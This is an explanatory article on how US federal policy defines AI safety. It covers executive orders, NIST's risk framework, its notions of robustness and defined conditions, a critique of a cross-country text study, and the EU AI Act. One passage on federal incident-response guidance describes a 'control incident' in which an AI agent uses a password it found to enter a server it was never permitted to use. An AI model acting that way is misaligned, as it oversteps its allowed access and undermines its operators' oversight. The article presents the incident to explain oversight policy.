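# How United States policy defines AI safety through robustness, context and voluntary frameworks

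## Which documents make up United States policy on AI safety, and which of them bind anyone?

United States policy on AI safety consists of the statutes, presidential orders, agency memoranda and technical guidance through which the federal government tries to limit harm from artificial intelligence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Congressional Research Service, found no federal law that creates broad authority over the development or use of AI. The service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described a mostly voluntary approach, in which agencies rely on partnerships with industry and on their existing powers.

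Congress defined AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Presidents Biden and Trump both adopted that wording in their executive orders. The definition is broad enough to cover spam filters and credit-scoring programs as well as chatbots.

Most of the documents are about risk, which combines the likelihood of an event with the severity of its consequences. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million both come to an expected loss of $1,000, yet few organisations would treat them alike. Other harms, such as a wrongful arrest, have no obvious dollar value. The AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023), pairs the same two quantities when it warns of practices that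 raise "the probability and magnitude of negative consequences". The AI RMF is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

### Legal force

The documents differ a good deal in whom they bind.

| Type of document | Who issues it | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Whomever the statute names: agencies, companies or individuals |
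| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies |
| Budget office memorandum | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Executive agencies |
| Agency rule | An agency with a power from Congress | The companies or people within the rule's scope |
| Agency guidance | An agency | Nobody outside the agency, though it indicates how officials read the law |
| NIST framework | NIST | Nobody, unless a law, rule or contract adopts it |
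| Company commitment | A company | The company, by its own choice |

Few federal laws deal with AI. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" since 2017, but the Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 that had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence bills. The broadest, the 2020 act, created a coordinating office and advisory bodies. Others gave duties to the government. The Advancing American AI Act, for example, requires most agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. None of these laws set a general safety requirement for private developers. Some states have gone further. According to the law firm Pillsbury, New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

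An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) ends, as such orders usually do, with a clause saying that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so someone harmed by an agency that ignores the order cannot use it as grounds to sue. An order also does not always bind the whole government. In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden excluded the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from the definition of "agency" and only encouraged them to help. A president can use an order to impose a duty on a company only where Congress has already granted the necessary power, and the next president can revoke the order.

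OMB, the White House budget office, turns statutes and orders into instructions for agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum directed agencies to speed up their use of AI and apply risk management practices. These instructions affect companies indirectly, when an agency that buys their product writes conditions into the contract. Agencies may also fail to carry out their duties. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on fully implementing federal AI requirements. The Congressional Research Service counted 31 still open in May 2025.

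Standards, guidelines and rules rank below statutes and orders. A standard is an agreed specification or definition, usually written by a committee of experts from industry and government. A guideline is advice on doing something well. A rule is law that an agency issues under authority from Congress, normally after inviting public comment on a draft. The agency can penalise those who break it.

Executive Order 14110 laid out a way for guidelines to become rules. The Secretary of Homeland Security was to incorporate the AI RMF into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, agencies with authority over that infrastructure were to take steps to make all or suitable parts of them mandatory through regulation or other action. Biden could order his agencies to begin this process, but whether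 a given operator ended up with an enforceable duty would still have depended on its regulator's statutory powers.

Company commitments have the least force of all. The best known are the promises that leading developers made to the White House in 2023.

### The main documents since 2019

- February 2019: President Trump signs Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI. It begins a national initiative that Congress later writes into law.
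- December 2020: Trump signs Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government's own work.
- October 2022: the White House science office publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles without legal force.
- January 2023: NIST publishes the AI RMF.
- October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which gives more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks.
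- January 2025: Trump, back in office, revokes Executive Order 14110 on the 20th. On the 23rd he signs Executive Order 14179, which makes it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".
- July 2025: the White House publishes the AI Action Plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for.
- June 2026: Trump signs the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which calls for a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities.

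The last of these surprised some observers. In December 2025 Trump had signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework to supersede state laws that his administration thought restrictive, and the new order seemed to move in the opposite direction, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*, an article on the trade site Manufacturing.net. The Congressional Research Service sees more continuity, with a lasting preference for voluntary arrangements even as attention has moved from safety, such as aligning systems with human values, towards security, such as protecting them from cyberattack.

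The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed on 20 January, revoked Executive Order 14110 along with 77 other actions. Executive Order 14179, signed three days later, already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Trump also named Executive Order 14148 as the source of the revocation in a letter to the House of Representatives that March, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Secondary sources disagree about which order revoked it. The OECD's policy database (2026) credits Executive Order 14179 and misdates that order to 20 January.

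The mistake is easy to make because the opening section of Executive Order 14179 says it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". The operative part directs Trump's advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The OECD entry is therefore also wrong to say that all actions under the old order were revoked immediately.

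### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Nearly all of Biden's order assigned work to federal agencies. Only Section 4.2 placed a duty on AI developers, requiring them to report to the government. Biden drew the authority from the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence.

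Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to. The order defined this as a model with broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. One example was a model that made it much easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon. The company had to report its training activities, how it protected them from intruders, and who owned and held the model's parameters. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what it had done in response.

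Such a definition is hard to apply to a model that is still in training. Until Commerce could write a better test, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if a cluster in a single data centre had fast enough internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running continuously at full capacity, would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in between eleven and twelve days. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of full capacity.

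Section 4.2 required only disclosure. A company whose model did badly in red-team tests had to give the government the results, but the section did not prohibit the company from releasing the model.

Commerce put the duty into practice. By September 2024 it had collected first responses to a mandatory survey of major developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a law firm's note to clients. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran the survey for Commerce, proposed a rule that would have required companies above the thresholds to file notifications every quarter. It argued that the information was vital for ensuring that the technology met strict standards of safety and reliability. The rule was still a proposal that November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements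 for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

It is hard to judge how much information the reporting duty could have produced. When Biden set the main threshold, it was reportedly higher than the computation used to train any model then in use. In a May 2025 analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, only one model, xAI's Grok-3, exceeded it, and the duty had ended by then. But companies also had to report models they were only planning, so the government could have learned of large projects before they were finished.

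Revoking Biden's order in January 2025 ended the reporting requirements for models and clusters. The AI RMF, a voluntary framework that NIST had published nine months before the order, remained in place.

### What each body can compel

OMB can compel federal agencies to follow its memoranda, but it has no general authority over AI companies. Sector regulators have authority over companies in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an unsafe medical device off the market, whether or not the device contains AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order the recall of a defective car. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deceiving its customers. These powers come from statutes, most of them much older than current AI technology, so revoking an executive order does not remove them.

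NIST, a measurement and standards laboratory within the Department of Commerce, cannot compel AI developers to do anything. Neither can the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests advanced models. In June 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would be renamed CAISI and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). There were few legal limits to lift, because the earlier institute had also worked by agreement with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, but other frontier developers had signed no such agreement.

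The renamed office was to make voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The AI Action Plan then assigned it to work with leading American developers, according to NIST.

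One product of this way of working is DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with CAISI under a joint research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said any policy decisions were up to the government.

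CAISI had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By late October its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the documents relevant here predate the change and use CAISI. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government, with "SI" where the 2025 text had "AI". On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment, as the successor to the AI RMF. Version 1.0 is the finished text while 2.0 remains a draft.

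## How do federal texts define a "safe" AI system?

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, explicitly defines safety, which most federal documents on AI do not. Under its definition, AI systems should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

### The definition, clause by clause

The definition applies to AI systems, which the summary of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) describes in much the same terms as Congress did in 2020. The same trained model can be part of both safe and unsafe systems. An image-recognition model does little damage if it makes a mistake sorting holiday photographs, but a hospital that used the same model to look for tumours could miss a tumour.

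Under this definition, a system is unsafe if it leads to a state of danger, whether or not anyone is hurt. A driverless car that drifts into the oncoming lane has endangered people even if the other drivers swerve in time. Indirect effects also count. Software that recommends ten times the right dose of a drug endangers the patient, although a nurse gives the injection.

NIST gives no figure for how likely harm must be before a state counts as dangerous. If any risk were enough, no car would be safe, because every car journey carries some risk of death. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment. In practice, much depends on an organisation's risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk it is ready to accept in pursuit of its aims.

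The definition of "safe" in NIST's AI RMF covers harm to life, health, property and the environment. Losses from a faulty trading program probably count as damage to property. A wrongful arrest after a false face match is harder to place, because the person has lost liberty, which is not on the list. NIST deals with harms of that kind under other headings, such as fairness and privacy. A system can therefore be safe in NIST's sense while treating people unjustly.

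### Who defines the conditions

The phrase "under defined conditions" limits the definition most, but NIST does not say who should define the conditions. NIST could hardly have done so itself, because it intended the framework for organisations of all sizes and sectors and calls it "use-case agnostic". Other passages suggest that the work falls to developers and to deployers, the organisations that put a system into use. NIST recommends giving deployers clear information about responsible use. It also suggests that subject experts help match a system's test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to the conditions of deployment. These checks show whether the system does what it is meant to do. Deciding whether AI suits a given purpose is "the joint responsibility of all AI actors", who include developers and deployers.

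Suppose a company sells a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The company has tested it under defined conditions, with adult patients, images from two makes of scanner, and a radiologist checking every result. A clinic then uses the program on children, at night, with no radiologist on duty. If the program misses a case and a child becomes seriously ill, the company can still claim that its product was safe under the conditions it had defined.

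Under this definition, a system is safe if it never leads to a dangerous state while operating under the defined conditions. A developer whose system fails this test can either improve the system or narrow the defined conditions to exclude those under which it fails, and if no conditions were defined, every system would count as safe.

Narrowing the conditions is often sensible. Medicine labels list who should not take the drug, and a developer that excludes children because it has no data on them gives the clinic useful information. The written conditions become a problem when they differ from how people actually use the product. Elsewhere in the chapter, NIST offers some protection against this by advising developers to measure accuracy on realistic test data that represent the conditions of expected use, but this advice does not cover unexpected uses.

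The definition does not cover a system operating outside its defined conditions. NIST's practical advice on safety goes further, mentioning real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended functioning, or to have a person intervene. Under resilience, NIST says that systems should "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". For instance, the X-ray program might refuse to assess an image of a child and send it to a doctor.

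### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

Safety is one of seven characteristics that NIST lists for a trustworthy AI system.

| Characteristic | What it means in the AI RMF |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps working without failure under given conditions |
| Safe | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
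| Secure and resilient | The system resists attack and unauthorised access, and it withstands or recovers from unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it, and someone answers for its outcomes |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system helps to safeguard autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting observation |
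| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Those responsible for the system address harmful bias and discrimination |

In its diagram of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, NIST shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others and "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box, because it relates to all the rest. NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness in the caption, so a system that does not do its job cannot be trustworthy, however secure or private it is. They are not sufficient, though, since spyware can work exactly as its maker intended and still be untrustworthy.

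Safety depends less on working properly than NIST's diagram suggests. A broken warehouse robot that never leaves its charging station is neither valid nor reliable, but it endangers nobody. NIST's ordering makes more sense for systems that people depend on. A car's automatic brake, for example, is dangerous if it fails to engage.

### Robustness

Under the heading "valid and reliable", NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to keep performing at the same level "under a variety of circumstances". Reliability is performance without failure for a given time under given conditions. The X-ray program is reliable if it works day after day on adult images from the two scanners its maker tested. It is robust if it also performs as well on images from a third scanner or on slightly blurred images.

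A robust system maintains its level of performance across different conditions, whether that level is high or low. A program that finds 60% of pneumonia cases on every scanner is more robust than one that finds 95% on one scanner and 70% on another, even though the second program finds more cases on both scanners. NIST therefore treats accuracy as a separate quality and notes that it can be in tension with robustness.

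NIST adds that a robust system should also "minimize potential harms to people" when someone uses it in a setting that its developer did not expect. This goes further than the definition of safety, which covers only defined conditions. An organisation that read only the passage on safety would find advice on simulation, "in-domain testing" (tests within the setting for which the system was designed), monitoring and shutdown, but would miss the advice on limiting harm in unexpected settings, which appears in the passage on validity.

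Maintaining performance and limiting harm can require different behaviour. A program designed to maintain performance gives a diagnosis from a child's X-ray, while one designed to limit harm may decline to. A test that measured only how far accuracy falls on unfamiliar images would not detect that difference. The added sentence also mentions harm to people but, unlike the safety definition, not harm to property or the environment.

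### The engineering source of the definitions

NIST took its definitions of safety, reliability, accuracy and robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It adapted its account of resilience from the same document, which is a technical specification (TS) and ranks below a full international standard. Its definition of validation comes from ISO 9000:2015, a standard on quality management.

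The vocabulary is general, and its definition of reliability applies to "an item", which could be a pump or a piece of software. Engineers have long worked with definitions of this type by listing the conditions under which a machine will operate, working out what could go wrong, and testing whether it does. NIST likewise advises AI developers to take cues from safety work in transportation and healthcare. Borrowing these terms also lets a company in one country use the same language as a customer or regulator in another.

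The method suits a product with a fixed task better than a general-purpose chatbot. The maker of an X-ray program can list the relevant patients and scanners, but a chatbot's developer cannot list every situation in advance, because users may ask for tax advice, computer code or help with a medical emergency. The developer could formally define the conditions by excluding medical advice in its terms of use, but many people would ask for it anyway. For such a system, the sentence about robustness in unexpected settings matters more than the safety definition.

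### Trade-offs

NIST warns that improving a system in one respect can make it worse in another. Its examples are conflicts between interpretability and privacy, and between predictive accuracy and interpretability. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects fairness.

A hospital might add random noise to its patient records so that nobody can identify an individual from them. The noise largely averages out across 40,000 records, but with only 40 records of a rare disease, it may hide the pattern that a diagnostic program needs to learn. The program would then work less well for those patients than for everyone else.

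According to NIST, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. That depends on the values at stake in the context, and organisations should decide in a transparent and justifiable way. NIST sets no minimum for any characteristic, but it describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is a reason not to let any of them become too weak. It comes closest to ranking them in its passage on safety, where it calls for the most urgent priority and the most thorough risk management for risks of serious injury or death.

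### Safety in other federal documents

Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in 2020, includes the principle that federal agencies' AI should be safe, secure and resilient. The order explains this mainly as resistance to weaknesses and malicious manipulation, so one of the earliest federal texts on the subject already treated safety largely as a security matter. A separate principle directly addresses the problem of undefined conditions by requiring agencies to keep their use of AI consistent with the use cases for which it was trained. An agency in the clinic's position would have departed from the order by using the X-ray program on children, whereas a private company that ignores the AI RMF breaks no rule.

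The White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. Its first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", is addressed to the public: "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems." The Blueprint recommends that developers consult affected communities, test systems before deployment, monitor them afterwards and guard against foreseeable unintended uses. The clinic's use of the program on children is easy to foresee, so the developer could not have met this principle just by testing on adults and leaving children out of the defined conditions. The Blueprint also recommends independent evaluation and recognizes that in some cases a developer should not deploy a system at all.

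Biden made safety and security the first principle of Executive Order 14110 in 2023. He called for standardised evaluations and for ways to reduce risks before a system was used. The order defines many terms, but not "safe". Its most precise language on danger is in the definition of a dual-use foundation model, the type of model that companies had to report. A model met that definition even if its developer added safeguards to stop users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities, so a company could not avoid reporting by adding a filter or promising that customers would use the model only in approved ways. The definition was based on what a model could do, whereas the AI RMF defines safety by what a system does under stated conditions.

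The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also leaves safety undefined, but it keeps much of the engineering side of the subject. It recommends research on interpretability, control and robustness, on the grounds that unpredictable behaviour makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. For safety-critical uses, it favours "secure-by-design" systems that can detect changes in their own performance and signs of attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

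### From "safety" to "security"

The Congressional Research Service observes that federal attention has moved from safety towards security, and changes in official names fit that observation. "Safety" disappeared from the title of NIST's testing office in June 2025. The National Security Agency (NSA) now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped to write *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a document from NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

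In the AI RMF, security concerns attacks and unauthorised access, while safety concerns danger to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause. A draft report that NIST (2026) released on 9 November covers security. It classifies attacks on agentic systems, which can act by themselves, and ways to reduce the damage. NIST invited comments on it until 18 December.

The key practices are harder to classify. NIST, NSA and CISA published them in October as cybersecurity information that refers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

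The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must set the limits of the agent's task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. For example, an agent working on a software bug in a test environment might find a password and use it to enter a server it has no permission to use.

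Such an incident involves no outside attacker. The AI RMF would place much of the response under safety, where NIST discusses shutting down systems that deviate from their intended functioning. Federal agencies are thus still working on a problem that NIST's framework treats as a safety problem, though they now publish the work as cybersecurity guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants that May, is similarly broad. It counts both cyberattacks and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as incidents.

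The change of vocabulary still affects which events officials are likely to notice. A chatbot that gives a sick person the wrong dose endangers that person's health, so it may fail the AI RMF's definition of safety. But it has not caused a control incident, because it stayed within its operator's limits. The agent that entered a forbidden server did cause one, even if nobody was in danger.

These publications are weak evidence of a government-wide change, because cybersecurity agencies would be expected to write about security. Both of NIST's November bulletins came from its Cybersecurity and Privacy Program. The AI RMF's broad definition of safety also remained in place throughout.

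### Why NIST now writes "SI"

The change from "AI" to "SI" comes from an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order is meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order's rationale is that today's technologies far exceed what people envisioned when the older term was first used. The order applies to agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes.

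The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that Congress adopted for artificial intelligence in 2020, so the new label covers the same technology as the old one, including spam filters. Giella notes that the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A company that makes simple scheduling software might therefore see "SI" in the title of a federal guideline and wrongly conclude that the guideline is irrelevant to its product.

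Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 60 days ended on 28 November.

By 30 September, the day after the order, NIST had given its 2017 web page the new title *Super intelligence*. Other agencies have been less consistent. Giella found both terms on a State Department page about AI supply chains, and "AI" in half of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

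### The revision of the AI RMF

NIST was already due to revise the AI RMF when Trump changed the label. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, according to a notice above its online text.

NIST could carry out this instruction without changing its definitions of safety and robustness, because neither mentions any of the three subjects. The chapter containing them does not mention misinformation or climate change, though its passage on fairness refers to equality and equity. The word "environment" in the safety definition comes from the international vocabulary and would cover a chemical spill as well as climate change.

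Cuts elsewhere in the framework could still affect how organisations look for danger. False medical information can endanger health, so a system that spreads it could be unsafe under the existing definition whether or not NIST mentions misinformation. But a company that relied on the framework for examples of risk would have one less reminder to check for it. Similarly, NIST argues in version 1.0 that a diverse team makes it easier to notice problems and identify risks. If nobody on the team testing the X-ray program has worked with children, it may not occur to them that a clinic would use it on a child. Supporters of removing such passages could argue that an organisation can look for these dangers without adopting a wider social policy, and that a technical framework should deal only with finding the dangers.

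NIST announced the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 with an illustration that names four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Version 1.0 has the same four. Govern covers an organisation's own rules, Map covers the context of a system, Measure covers the assessment of its risks, and Manage covers the response to them.

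## Do United States documents treat safety as engineering where others treat it as a right?

NIST took its definition of safety from an engineering vocabulary. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that American AI policy as a whole shares this view of safety, and that the European Union (EU) and China mean something else by the word. They compared official texts from 2023 to 2025 by measuring which words occur near each other, but their published counts only weakly support their conclusion about the United States. The three do differ in law, but mainly in what they require of companies and less in what they mean by "safety".

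### How the study measured closeness

Guo and Zhang divided each set of texts into tokens, usually single words, though they joined some phrases, such as "high risk", into one token. They then moved a 15-token window through the text and counted the windows in which each term appeared, alone or with another. They chose 15 to match the length of a complex clause in a policy document.

Raw counts favour common words, which turn up near almost everything. The authors therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

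PMI(x, y) = log<sub>2</sub> [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the share of all windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The normalised version (NPMI) puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1:

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / −log<sub>2</sub> P(x, y)

If one word appears in 10% of windows and another in 20%, they would appear together in 2% of windows by chance. If they appear together in 8%, that is four times the chance rate, so the PMI is 2 and the NPMI is about 0.55. An NPMI of 0 means that two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and an NPMI of 1 means that they never appear apart.

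### The results and the authors' reading

These are the three terms closest to "safety" in each set of texts. The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security.

| Texts | Closest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | robustness (0.383) | reliability (0.342) | risk mitigation (0.225) |
| European Union | health (0.517) | security (0.319) | trustworthy AI (0.270) |
| China | stability (0.242) | evaluation or testing (0.226) | rights and interests (0.225) |

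Guo and Zhang conclude that American policy treats AI as a system to be optimised, and safety as a measure of how well it works under stress. They say the EU treats AI as a product that needs certification before sale, with safety understood much as it is for machinery or medical devices, while China treats AI as infrastructure that the state must keep stable.

They also mapped the connections between terms. In the US texts, the terms with the most influential connections named fields of use such as education, employment and finance. In the EU texts they named procedures, led by "conformity assessment", and in the Chinese texts they concerned generated content and its labelling. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three governments use the same words for different objects, so technical adjustments cannot align their rules.

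In the doctoral dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) found a similar three-way contrast by another method. Du sorted the content of documents from 2017 to 2024 by theme and identified a rights-based approach in the EU, a market-driven one in the United States and a state-centric one in China. These findings support the broad political picture, but they concern how governments regulate and provide little evidence of what they mean by "safety".

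### A check of the published counts

For each pair of terms, Guo and Zhang give the number of windows containing "safety", the number containing the other term, and the number containing both. The column headings in the US table are out of order. The column labelled as shared windows has 280 in every row, so it must be the count for "safety" alone. The EU table has the same error, but the Chinese table does not. With the headings corrected, the counts are as follows.

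| Texts | Other term | Windows with "safety" | Windows with the other term | Windows with both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | robustness | 280 | 15 | 14 | 0.383 |
| US | reliability | 280 | 15 | 12 | 0.342 |
| EU | health | 1,626 | 975 | 715 | 0.517 |
| EU | robustness | 1,626 | 341 | 141 | 0.161 |
| China | stability | 2,294 | 135 | 128 | 0.242 |
| China | rights and interests | 2,294 | 75 | 75 | 0.225 |

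If the window moves one token at a time, a word that occurs once falls in 15 windows. The paper's figures fit this, since "employment" occurs 16 times in the US texts and falls in 240 windows (16 × 15). "Robustness" and "reliability", the two strongest US results, each fall in only 15 windows, so each result seems to rest on a single use of the word in the US texts.

The score also implies the total number of windows, N. With the counts for "robustness", the formula becomes:

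log<sub>2</sub>(N / 300) / log<sub>2</sub>(N / 14) = 0.383

The solution is about 2,000 windows, and the score for "reliability" gives the same total. With that many windows, "safety" and "robustness" would appear together in about two by chance, but they appear together in 14. One more use of "robustness" far from "safety" would cut the score from 0.383 to about 0.24. These totals are calculated from the published tables, and Guo and Zhang do not report them.

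Two thousand windows is very few for a collection of policy documents, since running text yields roughly one window per word. The 49 US terms in the paper's appendix are used 1,934 times in total, nearly as many times as there are windows. Most likely, the analysis dropped most other words before moving the window through the text. Each window would then hold 15 keywords and could span several sentences, so two terms could count as neighbours without appearing in the same clause.

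One document also seems to strongly influence the US term counts. The most frequent US term is "automated system", with 209 uses, three times as many as "AI system". It is the central term of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which was published before the study's period. The AI RMF uses "AI system" instead. It also uses "robustness" several times, so its full text was probably not counted.

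The headline result may even come from one sentence in the Blueprint, which lists "reliability, privacy, robustness, safety" among the qualities to be covered by the framework NIST was then preparing. "Robustness" is one place from "safety", so the two words would share 14 windows. "Reliability" is three places away and would share 12. Both figures match the published counts exactly, which suggests that this sentence is the source but does not prove it, since another text with the same spacing would produce the same counts.

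The Blueprint lists health, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance as "sensitive domains", where personal data need extra protection. Repeating that list a few times could explain why education, employment and finance are prominent. Guo and Zhang instead take the prominence of these sectors as a sign that the United States leaves regulation to agencies and markets in each sector.

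"Right" connects to a larger share of the other terms in the US texts (0.367) than in the EU texts (0.306), so the tables do not show that American texts neglect rights either, although some of the US uses may just be the Blueprint's title. In the Chinese texts, every window that contains "rights and interests" also contains *anquan*. The term scores slightly below "stability" only because it is rarer.

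The European link between safety and health is much stronger, with 715 shared windows. This is probably largely because the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" recurs throughout EU legislation on AI.

### What American and European texts mean by safety

"Safety as a right" is a poor description of the European position, because EU law treats safety and fundamental rights as separate things to protect. A faulty robot arm threatens safety, while a program that rejects job applicants because they are women threatens a fundamental right, even if nobody is in physical danger. The AI RMF similarly covers safety and fairness under separate headings.

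The EU's description of safety also resembles the AI RMF's, which covers life, health, property and the environment. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, software in a product performs a "safety function" if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to "the health and safety of persons or property". Software meant only for convenience or better performance does not qualify. The provider (the company that supplies the system) determines the intended purpose. European companies can thus influence how the law classifies their products by how they describe them, much as an American developer can narrow the conditions under which it calls a system safe.

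Robustness matters in Europe as well. The same law lists poor robustness among the risks that the AI Act's requirements address. In Guo and Zhang's EU texts, "robustness" appears with "safety" in 141 text windows, ten times as many as in the US texts. A European inspector and a NIST engineer would probably agree on most of what makes an automatic brake safe.

Aviation has taken the engineering approach further than either side has. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, note that a critical aircraft function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. They found no comparable figure for acceptable risk in the EU AI Act, the AI RMF or China's rules.

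### The duties in the EU AI Act

The clearest difference is that the EU AI Act, unlike the AI RMF, is binding law. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses are those that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Some limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, and the Act does not regulate systems with minimal or no risk.

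A system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product that needs an outside check under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as recruitment, education, credit and biometric identification.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A company that sells software for ranking job applications, for example, will have to complete this assessment before putting a new program on the EU market. In the United States, civil rights law already prohibits discrimination in hiring, but no general federal AI law requires the company to assess the program first. The difference is smaller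 for the program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, because American medical device law already applies to it.

"Certified" can suggest more outside scrutiny than the Act provides. An independent "notified body" takes part in some assessments, but among the uses in Annex III, it currently does so only for biometric systems. The company with the recruitment software would assess its own product. Levy and Perl cite legal scholarship that criticises the Act because providers largely certify their own compliance.

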